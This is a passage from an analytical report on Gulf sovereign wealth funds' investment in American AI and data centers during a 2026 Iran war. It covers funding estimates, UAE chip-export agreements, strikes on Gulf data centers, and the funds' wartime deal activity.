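The total may be too high. Times Kuwait's *Kuwait invests $9bn in AI and digital sectors*, which describes the same Global SWF report, lists KIA's $6 billion and another $3 billion for AI as spending over five years. This is more believable because KIA invested only $6.5 billion in total in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM, and spending $6 billion of that on digital businesses would have left almost nothing for other purchases. If KIA's spending was spread evenly over the five years, the three funds' total for 2025 falls to about $18 billion.

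"Digitalisation" is also a much wider category than AI. EnterpriseAM reports that Mubadala spent $4.9 billion on AI in 2025, ADIA $1.2 billion and ADQ $1 billion. Their combined $7.1 billion is about 1 percent of the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026. That total may be too high, because Mubadala's listed investments include a $1.4 billion round for Crusoe, the developer of the first Stargate site, and that figure looks like the size of the whole round rather than Mubadala's share.

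Other gaps make the figures too low. Global SWF's main count of seven Gulf funds leaves out Humain, which put $3 billion into xAI. It also leaves out MGX, unless the consultancy counts some of MGX's deals under Mubadala. George reported for Reuters that state investors don't disclose many of their direct deals, so one study of those deals captured "the tip of the iceberg", in the words of its researcher Capapé.

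None of these counts covers ordinary shareholdings either. The *Annual Review* (2026) of IFSWF, an association of sovereign wealth funds, says that most assets outside direct deals are in listed and passive investments that the association cannot observe. State-owned funds worldwide held an estimated $2.2 trillion of shares in seven large American technology companies, according to *US AI Boom Drew Half of All Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*. The portion held by Gulf funds is unknown. If a Gulf fund sold its Microsoft shares, Microsoft would lose no cash, but its share price might fall.

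### Why a small investment can support a large loan

The ratios also don't reflect how investors' money helps projects borrow. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion, with $300 million from investors and $700 million from lenders, the same mix that MGX and its partners planned for their AI Infrastructure Partnership. If the building sells for only $800 million, the lenders still get all their money back and the investors lose $200 million. Without the investors, the lenders would have taken that loss, so they may refuse to lend until somebody else agrees to take the first losses.

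At that ratio, lenders add $2.33 for each dollar from an investor. A Gulf fund that drops out before construction could therefore stop a project more than three times the size of its contribution. If the whole $22.9 billion had gone into projects like this, it would have supported about $76 billion of construction, roughly 10 percent of the hyperscalers' planned spending. The real figure must be much lower, since a large part of the money bought shares in existing companies or had little to do with data centers.

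Any other investor who takes the same risk can attract the same loans, so the multiplier applies only to Gulf money that nobody replaces. Gulf money is easier to replace when a data center's future tenant is rich. Fitzgerald reports that Meta has agreed to pay 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas and to lease them once they open. Other investors and lenders have to supply the remaining $33 billion or so, but they can expect rent from one of the world's largest companies.

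Projects that have only been announced are the easiest to lose. *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters*, a note by Zabelin for the research firm PitchBook, lists three large Gulf-backed plans for the United States. ADQ and the American investor Energy Capital Partners planned to put $25 billion into data centers and power, while the Dubai property company DAMAC and Saudi Arabia's DataVolt each planned to invest about $20 billion. Losing all three would remove about $65 billion over several years, roughly what the four hyperscalers spent in four weeks of the third quarter. That $65 billion probably includes loans and money from American partners.

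### Where the large estimates came from

| Figure | Apparent origin | What it covers | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion in AI pledges | White House total, May 2025 | Trade and investment of every kind | Wrong for AI |
| Over $300 billion in AI plans | The Information, early in the war | Planned spending, including in the Gulf | Fair as a count of plans |
| A quarter of investment committed to AI over five years | Jack Selby, spring 2026 | Not defined | Very unlikely |
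| 18% of AI funding outside Big Tech | An online newsletter | Not defined | Unsupported |

The $2 trillion figure spread through a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) on 25 March and by the Taipei Times. Olson attributed it to "some estimates" of long-term Middle Eastern pledges to the AI boom. The amount matches the White House's total for Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, a total that included airliners, weapons and oil production.

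A larger version of the figure seems to have changed meaning in the same way. Pasquali (2025), in *The multi-trillion dollar deals agreed on Trump's trip*, reported that the White House counted nearly $2.5 trillion in AI, aviation, defense and energy deals. During the war, *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, described roughly $2.5 trillion as commitments to "U.S.-linked technology investments". The three governments did promise sums of that order, but much of the money was not for technology.

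There is firmer support for the figure of $300 billion. Kruppa reported in The Information, a technology news site, that the war was complicating Gulf plans to spend more than this amount on data centers, chips and other AI investments. Wang, in *Iran conflict threatens Gulf data center boom as attacks mount*, also described the sum as expected spending. By April, however, Epoch AI was writing that Gulf AI investments had "reportedly added up to" $300 billion, which sounds like money already invested.

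Selby, the investor who warned of force majeure claims, told CNBC that about half of Middle Eastern AI funding was for data centers in the region. That estimate would leave $150 billion for the rest of the world, including the United States, or $30 billion a year over five years. The yearly figure is close to Global SWF's figures for 2025.

Selby's other estimate is much harder to accept. He said that Middle Eastern investors accounted for roughly a quarter of global investment committed to AI over the next five years. If the four hyperscalers just kept spending at their 2026 rate, they would spend about $3.7 trillion over those five years. To supply a quarter of the total, Middle Eastern investors would have to add $1.2 trillion, four times the reported Gulf plans. Selby may have left out hyperscaler spending that is planned but not yet under contract, in which case his estimate is of little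 use for judging the industry as a whole.

*The Hormuz Chokehold affects AI funding too*, a newsletter post by highabsolutevalue, gives the 18 percent figure without a source. If $22.9 billion were 18 percent of AI funding outside Big Tech, that funding would total about $127 billion, and large technology companies would have supplied around half of the OECD's $258.7 billion. That is possible, given how much they invest in developers, but the calculation also counts all the "digitalisation" money as AI. The $7.1 billion that went into AI itself would be under 6 percent of the same $127 billion.

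The newsletter also says that sovereign funds supplied 31 percent of all AI-related capital, and cites a figure of nearly $66 billion for 2025. That figure, from the consultancy Global SWF, covers state-owned investors everywhere, including public pension funds, and again combines AI with other digital businesses. According to Global SWF, all state-owned investors put only $21 billion into AI itself over six years.

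### Patterson's warning about debt

Patterson doesn't expect Gulf money to stop. The Gulf states normally earn more from the rest of the world than they spend there, and they have to invest the surplus somewhere. She worries that a temporary drop would come when AI companies needed more capital than ever. Hyperscalers would borrow more, their shareholders would worry about the debt, and a fall in a few very large stocks could pull down the whole market and then consumer confidence.

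Patterson cites Meta, whose shares she says fell more than 20 percent in a week after it announced a $30 billion bond issue in October 2025. A single company's share price is weak evidence, because it can fall for several reasons at once, but the example does show that investors may punish a rich company for borrowing when they already doubt its spending.

The hyperscalers' finances weakened in 2026, but lost Gulf money can explain very little of it. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion a year later, according to Fitzgerald. Their spending was growing faster than their income. The $147 billion drop is more than six times the three Gulf funds' entire AI and digital investment in 2025.

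The weaker cash position strengthens Patterson's argument in one respect. A company with a large surplus can keep spending when bond investors are nervous, but Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Google also had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, so it can't simply stop spending if borrowing becomes expensive. A shock to lenders' confidence would hurt more in late 2026 than a year earlier, whether it started in the Gulf or elsewhere.

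### Whether hyperscalers were more exposed than developers

Unlike Patterson, Olson argued that hyperscalers were more exposed to the war than OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly because of energy and chips. Natural gas supplies about 40 percent of the power for American data centers. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, gets most of its helium from Qatar and about a third of its fuel from the Middle East. Developers had paying subscribers and business customers, and could postpone training new models, their most energy-intensive work.

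For financing, though, OpenAI and Anthropic relied more on outside investors than the four hyperscalers did. Over the year to September 2026, the hyperscalers together still covered their capital spending from their own operations, and they could also sell bonds. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing quickly, with annual revenue running at about $25 billion and $19 billion in March, according to the column, but they raised far more that spring, $122 billion and $65 billion respectively. Gulf funds bought shares from both companies.

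The energy argument was also weaker than it looked. Epoch AI pointed out that the closure of Hormuz raised gas prices in Europe and Asia but not in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. American export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not take much more of that gas. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year to power an Nvidia H100 chip, which could rent for more than $15,000 a year.

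Chipmakers could also absorb higher prices. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, spent less than 3 percent of its 2024 revenue on electricity at average industrial prices. Epoch AI also expected chipmakers to outbid other users for scarce helium, though with less confidence. The hyperscalers' record spending in the third quarter suggests the war had not caused a crippling shortage. Microsoft did cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, but Fitzgerald does not connect the delay with the Gulf.

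Olson was right that the developers' customers gave them some protection, but investment from the hyperscalers also protected them, which the column did not discuss. Amazon had promised $50 billion to OpenAI just before the war, and hyperscalers had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's May round. The developers were more exposed to a loss of Gulf money, but they had rich partners who wanted them to keep buying computing power.

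That protection could make them less independent. The newsletter that published the 18 percent figure argued more convincingly that scarce capital would strengthen Big Tech, because fewer rivals could match its spending. If Amazon or Google replaced a Gulf fund as a shareholder, the developer would have its money but depend more on a company that also sells AI.

### What could replace Gulf money

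In the second week of the war, Amazon sold roughly $50 billion of bonds in the United States and Europe, and investors ordered more than it sold, according to The Information. That was more than twice what the three Gulf funds invested in AI and digital technology in 2025. If the hyperscalers had to replace that investment by borrowing another $22.9 billion at 5 percent, the interest would be about $1.1 billion a year, which is what they spent on capital projects every 12 hours in the third quarter.

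The war could still make borrowing harder for everyone. Expensive oil raises inflation, which may lead central banks to keep interest rates high. On $50 billion of debt, one extra percentage point costs $500 million a year. Amazon can afford that, but a company that borrows most of the money for a data center may not.

CNBC reported that OpenAI sought $50 billion from the Gulf's big funds early in 2026 in exchange for new shares. In March, a group that included MGX contributed about $10 billion, so unless other Gulf money came in through outside managers, OpenAI got at least $40 billion less from the region than it wanted. It still completed a $122 billion round, which is probably the best evidence that a leading developer could replace Gulf investors.

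Stock-market listings were another source of money. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. Together with Amazon's bonds and the spring rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic, these sales come to about $393 billion, 17 times the Gulf total for 2025. Some of this money may be counted twice, since Amazon borrowed $50 billion about two weeks after it promised the same amount to OpenAI. Strong demand for AI kept many investors interested. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found demand "hot" in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

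But AI companies raised all this money while the Gulf was still investing, so their fundraising doesn't show how much they could have raised without it. MGX bought shares in both of the spring rounds and in Anthropic's listing, and by July Global SWF's *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026) found no sign of a slowdown among the main Gulf funds. A sudden withdrawal might also have frightened other investors, who could have suspected that the Gulf funds knew something they didn't.

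Patterson sees no obvious replacement of the same size for Gulf money, because Japan, Norway and Singapore have smaller pools of capital or different strategies. But large investors have replaced each other before. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from more than $55 billion in 2016 to about $3.8 billion in 2025, and over the same decade the Gulf became the main source of state money.

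Patterson's list of alternatives to Gulf money may be too short. Canada's eight largest public pension funds invested $61 billion worldwide in 2025 and Singapore's state funds invested $31 billion, according to Global SWF. Together, that is about three-quarters of what the seven main Gulf funds invested. But those investors already have plans for their money, and a pension fund that has to pay retirees has less freedom to invest in an unprofitable AI company.

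Gulf money would be hardest to replace for companies that rent out computing power but lack a hyperscaler's income. Epoch AI noted that the finances of some of these "neoclouds" were reportedly shaky, and that a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could be enough to kill a project. They often can't sell bonds as cheaply as Amazon or raise billions from the public as Anthropic did. Private lenders were an obvious alternative, but in March small investors were already pulling money out of Blue Owl and Blackstone's lending funds, for reasons that had little to do with the war. A Gulf fund willing to take the first losses was worth more to these companies than its small share of the industry's total funding would suggest.

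## What Gulf governments want from Washington in return

Gulf governments invest in American AI partly for profit, but they also want Washington to let them buy advanced chips and run data centers with American companies, and to defend them. The UAE has the most explicit bargain. In May 2025 it promised to match the AI data centers it hosts at home with investment in American ones, and the United States planned to let it buy far more of the chips whose export it had restricted since 2023. A Gulf state that cut its American investments in 2026 therefore risked losing some of this support as well as the investment income.

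### The terms of the 2025 agreement

The agreement centers on a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 is to build the campus and operate it with American companies, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers may use its computing power. OpenAI is a main tenant, with a project called Stargate UAE.

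According to the White House summary, the UAE has committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. The wording is broad enough that a loan to a developer in Ohio or a minority stake in someone else's project might count. The official summaries include no deadline or penalty.

A Bloomberg report from October 2025, republished by NDTV as *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), says the UAE will invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it receives. Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 chips a year. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, a full year's shipments would require $20 billion of UAE investment. That is a seventh of the $140 billion a year that the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge implies, but it is much easier to enforce because Washington can hold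 back the next shipment.

Washington seems to have tied the first permits to Emirati investment. By October the Commerce Department had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies operating in the UAE. A US official said the licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States. Microsoft's licenses, issued in September, allowed it to ship more than 60,000 chips, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

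G42 received no licenses in that round, and the slow pace frustrated some Emirati officials. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that the original plan had set aside for it. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador welcomed the decision and pointed to Emirati investments in American data centers.

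The security conditions address an American fear that chips sold to the Gulf will end up in China. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the ambassador promised regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments. Some of Trump's own officials still thought Washington got too little in return, especially on China, for raising the limit to 500,000 chips a year from about 100,000 in an earlier plan.

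Washington considered extending this kind of bargain to other countries. On 5 March 2026, around the time the FT reported the reviews, Reuters' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (2026) described a draft rule under which foreign states might have to invest in American data centers, or give security guarantees, to buy large numbers of chips. The threshold was 200,000 chips, according to Freifeld (2026), who reported about a week later that the administration had withdrawn the draft. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

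### The reviews as a message to Washington

Protection is the oldest of the Gulf governments' demands on Washington. Gulf states bought American weapons, hosted American bases and invested in the American economy. A CSIS commentary says they bet that "alignment was the price of protection". Then Iran attacked them in retaliation for a war that the United States and Israel had started. The commentary describes advisers in Gulf royal courts asking whether their ties to Washington had bought security or made them targets.

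This anger is the main reason to read the reviews as political pressure. The FT article, as reprinted by Dawn, suggested that cuts to investment in Western states "may raise the pressure on Trump to seek a diplomatic strategy". The Daily Star's commentary said the rethink could be a way to "register irritation at Washington". Khalaf al-Habtoor, a prominent Emirati businessman, asked Trump on social media who had given him the authority "to drag our region into a war".

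None of these people spoke for a government or a wealth fund. The officials who disclosed the reviews cited budget reasons, so the political explanation is mostly an inference by outsiders. The inference is reasonable because Gulf rulers rarely criticize an American president in public, and investment is one of the few ways they can show displeasure quietly.

It is less clear what Gulf governments would have asked for in the message. The FT reported that Gulf states had urged Trump not to attack Iran. But a senior European official told the Washington Post that they "were not totally against the war" at first, because Abu Dhabi and Riyadh thought a quick, decisive victory might help them. Their attitude began to change before the April talks, when they saw that Iran's government would neither fall nor reopen the Strait of Hormuz. If that is right, some governments in early March may have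 wanted a quick US victory more than an end to the fighting.

The cost of the war was a more consistent complaint. "Trump started this war, and we are paying the price," a Gulf official said in August, according to a Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Frustration with Trump grows among U.S.’s Persian Gulf allies, officials say* (2026). The report does not quote the official asking for compensation. The closest any Gulf state came to publicly requesting money was the UAE's inquiry in April about a swap line, which would have been a loan.

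### Why leaving American AI was a weak threat

A Gulf threat to move AI investment away from the United States may not be credible. In April Semafor argued that Gulf investors would not move tens of billions of dollars to foreign competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI "because they don't exist". This slightly overstates the case, because China has serious AI developers. But a Gulf fund that backed them heavily would revive the fear of chips being diverted to China, which had led to restrictions on its country's chip purchases.

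Chinese chips were not much of an alternative either. In 2025 Huawei offered potential Emirati customers a few thousand older-model chips and remote access to better machines in China, but it had won little business by July. Washington was planning to approve hundreds of thousands of American chips a year.

Semafor's argument is a better reason to doubt that Gulf funds would switch to other investments than to doubt that they would pause new ones. A fund doesn't need an alternative to OpenAI if its government wants the money at home, and Silicon Valley would notice a year without new investments. The risk to the Gulf states' access to American chips and protection is a stronger reason to doubt the threat, because it applies to a pause as well.

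The Daily Star's commentary concluded that selling MGX's stakes in OpenAI and Stargate might hurt the UAE more than the United States, because Abu Dhabi wants to be an AI hub and still needs Nvidia's chips. It also found other obvious snubs impractical. The three Gulf states that had pledged money to Trump had put $24 billion behind Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, and PIF was putting $30 billion into Electronic Arts, but a buyer can rarely back out of a nearly finished deal. Smaller gestures were easier, such as dropping a $4 billion sports partnership or buying more weapons in Europe.

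Gulf officials understood that they depended on Washington. "Whatever we do, we cannot say no to the United States", the official who complained about the cost of the war told the Post. The UAE's ambassador presented this dependence as a selling point. "We are not hedging", he said in a statement quoted on the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, adding that the UAE was "all in on American tech".

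Each state stood to lose something different from the threat. The UAE had the most to lose in chips. Kuwait appears to have had no chip agreement of this kind, so it would have lost less by cutting its American AI investments, but it also had fewer to cut and still relied on American troops for its defense.

### Telling a signal from a budget exercise

The same review could serve both purposes, so its existence proves neither. The two explanations do predict different behavior.

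| Evidence | If the review was mainly about the budget | If it was mainly a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Assets considered for cuts | Whatever saves cash soonest, in any country | Prominent American deals, especially those close to Trump |
| Timing of cuts | Follows revenue and borrowing costs | Follows American decisions about the war |
| Private talks with Washington | Little need for them | A Gulf official names what would stop the cuts |
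| After an American concession | Cuts continue while the deficit lasts | Cuts stop even if the deficit remains |
| States that cut most | Those with the largest losses, probably Kuwait and Qatar | Those with the largest pledges to Trump |

Most of what the official told Reuters in March fits the first explanation. The review applied to holdings worldwide, and governments would wait until after the war to decide how to cover their losses. A threat intended to end the war would have had to take effect during it.

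The publicity fits the second explanation better. A finance ministry gains nothing from telling two international news organizations that it may sell assets, and doing so could lower the price it gets for them. Most likely, the reviews were real budget work and somebody saw a political use in making them public.

If the review was a threat, the UAE undercut it within two weeks of the FT report, when its ambassador promised to speed up investment in the United States. No record has become public of a Gulf official telling an American official that investment depended on a ceasefire or on help with costs, which would be the best evidence that the review was meant as a signal.

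In August Saudi Arabia sent a clearer message by signing a mutual defense agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, which the European official described as "a signal to the U.S." Some Gulf governments had also begun to debate whether hosting large American bases was worthwhile. Both steps directly concern protection, and governments could take them without selling wealth fund assets.

### Data centers become targets

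On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services, according to CSIS, and AWS advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. The list included facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, which Iran described as legitimate military infrastructure.

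CSIS writes that the AWS systems hosting Gulf banks and public services also processed targeting data for American military operations. If so, the partnership that brought American cloud companies to the Gulf also gave Iran a reason to attack them, and Gulf governments had little say in how the US military used the equipment.

Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, was more hopeful in an opinion piece for Semafor. He noted that only three of the Gulf's 233 data centers were hit and that operators rerouted the work. The count is a fair measure of physical damage, but it understates the disruption. Cloud companies usually back up each site with others nearby, so losing two in the same country at once can affect many more customers than losing two unrelated sites. Ma also called the Gulf's AI system "remarkably fireproof", which was premature because he was writing a few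 weeks into a war that had not ended by December.

Investors may worry more about the next attack than about the damage already done. At a conference in Miami in late March, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said the region faced a "risk premium" because data centers could be "blown up". This premium raises the cost of insurance and borrowing. If lenders to a $10 billion data center provide $7 billion and ask for one extra percentage point of interest, the owners pay $70 million more a year, before any increase in insurance. They could avoid that expense by building in Texas.

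Stargate UAE nevertheless seems to have gone ahead. Before the war, the ambassador had expected 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus to open in 2026. On a page updated after the fighting resumed in July, the embassy says construction is under way and raises the 2026 figure to 500 megawatts. It also says the first Nvidia chips had arrived by May. These claims come from a government promoting its own project, and construction can fall behind without an announcement. Even 500 megawatts would be only a tenth of the planned campus, so most of the decisions about building under threat of attack are still to come.

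Under the matching duty, the UAE would owe less investment in the United States if attacks stopped construction of this campus in Abu Dhabi, because it would have less computing power to match. Iran could therefore reduce Emirati funding for American AI without the UAE breaking any promise. The UAE might still invest the money in American data centers, which are out of Iran's range, but the agreement would no longer require it.

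**Saudi projects** were more spread out. Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh, PIF had a $10 billion partnership with Google Cloud, and Nvidia was to supply Humain with up to 600,000 chips. The American approval of November 2025 covered less than 6 percent of that number, so Humain needed many more licenses regardless of the war.

CSIS reported that companies about to start building had to ask how a board could approve a ten-year commitment within range of Iranian missiles, but named no canceled project. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, confirmed a week after the strikes that its $20 billion AI partnership with QIA would proceed. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reported that technology experts told a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. The Houthi attacks on Riyadh's airport came four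 months later, so the experts' comments are weak evidence about Saudi Arabia.

### What Washington offered during the war

Neither Trump nor his officials appear to have responded to the reviews on the record. When the Post asked about Gulf frustration in August, an unnamed White House official said that Trump "has extraordinary relationships with all of our Gulf partners". The administration's export decisions show more clearly how it treated Gulf governments.

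On 10 July, two days after Trump declared the memorandum with Iran over, the Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE. The UAE government and certain companies can now receive AI chips without a license for each shipment. In return, the UAE "reaffirmed" its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The department also made it easier for the UAE to buy military equipment.

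The text of the rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), approves different buyers on different terms:

| Buyer | Access to AI chips in the UAE |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No license needed |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No license needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No license needed |
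| MGX | License needed, but the bureau "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies | License needed unless the bureau approves them |

The rule gives Washington less leverage over the UAE. In 2025 officials could time each permit to match the UAE's investment plans, but they can no longer do that for buyers who don't need permits. Washington retains some leverage over G42, which must either become an American company or apply for a new approval to keep its status after 6 April 2027. G42's access to chips will therefore be under review about a year after the first ones arrived.

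The bureau justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help with Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran. A Western diplomat told the Post that Emirati forces had carried out "numerous" strikes on Iranian territory. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. On this evidence, the UAE won better access to chips by supporting the war and promising more investment, so it is hard to argue that a threat to withdraw money produced the concession.

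The rule also cites the UAE's direct investment in the United States as a reason, putting it at over $1 trillion. That figure comes from the UAE, and American statistics do not support it.

Critics suspected that the administration had another motive for the rule. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. The payment makes it harder to tell how much of the UAE's better treatment came from its investment in American AI, though it does not prove that MGX received a favor.

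Qatar signed an AI agreement and a memorandum on critical minerals with the United States in late November 2026, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026). The AI agreement aims to ease access to advanced technology and promote "reciprocal investments", according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). The main points listed by Arab News don't specify a number of chips or an amount to invest, so the pact looks much looser than the UAE's duty to match.

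The United States and Qatar signed the agreement during talks that also covered Qatar's security. They reviewed a $38 billion defense agreement, discussed improving Qatar's air and missile defenses, and restated their commitment to free passage through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Indian Awaaz's *US, Qatar to strengthen cooperation in defence, trade and technology* (2026). Qatar was still offering to invest even though it had lost three-quarters of its oil and gas revenue in the previous quarter.

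## What Gulf funds invested after the reviews began

Gulf wealth funds invested $53.9 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier first half, although several analysts had expected the war to slow them down. In October the consultancy Global SWF forecast $136 billion for the whole year. Among the five biggest spenders, only Qatar's QIA clearly slowed. These totals leave out asset sales and seem to include some deals long before any money changes hands, so they are better evidence that the funds still wanted to invest than that they had cash to spare.

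### The forecasts of a slowdown

In April Diego López, the founder of Global SWF, which later counted the deals, told Semafor that overseas investment would probably slow if the war dragged on. He expected governments to reuse their methods from the COVID-19 pandemic. ADIA and KIA might help fund government budgets and buy fewer private assets, while other funds might rescue airlines or finance arms makers at home. Either course would leave less money for investments abroad.

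López's colleague Daniel Brett made a similar forecast for Abu Dhabi, according to EnterpriseAM's *Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth funds could repurpose their strategies toward critical sectors*. Brett wrote that the emirate's funds might scale back or turn to "resilience investments" such as logistics and defense if the Strait of Hormuz stayed disrupted for long. Rachel Ziemba, a political-risk adviser whom DW cited in March, thought funds might have to keep empty hotels in business. Karen Young of Columbia University expected funds to take longer over each decision. Aka, the consultant who spoke to Mills and colleagues, expected new commitments to slow.

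Not everyone expected a slowdown. Tim Callen, the economist who doubted that a review was likely, saw no big effect on overseas strategies "at this stage", but said a longer war could change that. López thought Mubadala was well placed to buy bargains, as PIF had done during the pandemic.

The gloomier forecasts mostly depended on a long war. The war was long, and traffic through Hormuz was still far below normal in November, so the year's deals are a fair test of those forecasts.

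### What Global SWF counted

| Period | Amount | Funds covered | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Almost $25 billion | PIF, Mubadala and QIA | April |
| March to May | Almost $26 billion | PIF, Mubadala, QIA, ADIA and L'imad | June |
| January to June | $53.9 billion in 108 deals | Gulf funds, probably the main seven | July |
| Full year, forecast | $136 billion | Gulf funds | October |

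The rows overlap and cover different funds, so adding them would count some deals twice. The first row is weak evidence about the war because the fighting began on 28 February, two-thirds of the way through the quarter. The second covers only wartime months. Global SWF's *June 2026 Report* (2026) found that Gulf funds invested faster in that period than in the five years before the war.

TRENDS MENA's *Top Middle East sovereign wealth funds invested $38.2 billion in 58 deals* gives the same consultancy's figures for five Gulf funds in the first half of 2024. The 2026 total was about 40 percent higher and the number of deals nearly doubled, so the average deal shrank from roughly $660 million to $500 million. The later count probably includes two more funds, but both are fairly small investors, so they probably don't account for most of the increase.

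State-owned investors worldwide put $143.6 billion into 366 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Global SWF, which attributes the record value of their assets to a quick market recovery. The Gulf funds supplied about 38 percent of that money, down from 43 percent in 2025. They set an investment record when most large investors were spending more, so the strong market may have hidden a reduction in their investment caused by the war.

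The October forecast comes from a Global SWF note, *Gulf SWFs' frenetic activity continues despite Iran war*. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that Mubadala had invested $26.2 billion by then, more than any other Gulf fund. Global SWF publishes its annual count on 1 January, so the actual total for 2026 was not available in early December.

Gulf funds invested about $29.26 billion in technology and digital infrastructure worldwide in the first ten months of 2026, according to *29 26 مليار دولار استثمارات الخليج بالتكنولوجيا* (2026), a November report in the Kuwaiti newspaper Al-Anba. Mubadala, KIA and QIA together invested $22.9 billion in AI and digital businesses in all of 2025. The 2026 figure may cover more funds and a wider range of companies, so the increase could be smaller than it looks.

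### The wartime quarter, fund by fund

The National broke down investment by fund from the start of the war to the end of May. The table compares that period with each fund's average quarter in 2025, calculated from annual Global SWF figures that EnterpriseAM reported. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Fund | Average quarter, 2025 | March to May 2026 | In developed markets | In emerging markets |
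|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 9.1 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Mubadala | 8.2 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| ADIA | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| QIA | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| L'imad (ADQ in 2025) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 27.3 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 11.0 |

The five funds invested about 7 percent less in the wartime quarter than in an average quarter of 2025, so "no slowdown" is a little too strong. The drop is consistent with Global SWF's finding because Global SWF used the previous five years as its benchmark, and 2025 was an unusually busy year.

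A large video-game deal inflates each column. PIF's $29 billion share of the Electronic Arts purchase made up about 80 percent of its 2025 total. In March 2026 Savvy Games, which PIF owns, agreed to pay $6 billion for the game developer Moonton. Without those two deals, the five funds invested at almost the same pace in both periods, with $20.1 billion in an average quarter of 2025 and $19.4 billion from March to May 2026.

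**QIA** invested about $2 billion less per quarter after 1 March, according to Global SWF. The drop from its 2025 average was only about $700 million, so the consultancy must have compared it with a busier period. By either measure, QIA slowed its investing while Qatar was losing most of its oil and gas income, which fits the budget explanation for the March reviews.

**Mubadala** invested $15.2 billion in the first half, more than any other sovereign wealth fund, though its wartime quarter was slower than its 2025 average. It then sped up, investing about $11 billion in the third quarter if the half-year and October figures use the same method, compared with an average of $7.6 billion a quarter in the first half. López's guess that it would take advantage of the crisis looks right, although the totals don't show whether it got bargains.

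**ADIA** invested 50% more than in an average quarter of 2025, mostly in emerging markets, which was roughly the opposite of what López had suggested. Abu Dhabi may never have needed to draw on the fund, since the emirate could still export oil through its pipeline to Fujairah and had borrowed early in the war.

The breakdown omits KIA, which matters because Kuwait faced the deepest contraction of the four largest Gulf economies. In June, Global SWF found that only QIA had slowed among the five biggest spenders. KIA invested just $6.5 billion in 2025, so it could have stopped investing altogether without much effect on the Gulf total. It joined a large American data-center venture in June, but one commitment does not show that its overall pace held up.

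The forecasters seem to have overestimated how closely the funds' investments follow each year's oil income. The GCC's funds manage about $5.7 trillion, so $53.9 billion was less than 1 percent of their assets, an amount they can cover from dividends, interest and the sale of older holdings. Governments also borrowed to cover much of their lost income, which left the funds freer to invest. Abu Dhabi, whose finances showed the least strain, accounted for about half of all the Gulf funds' deals.

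### Where the money went

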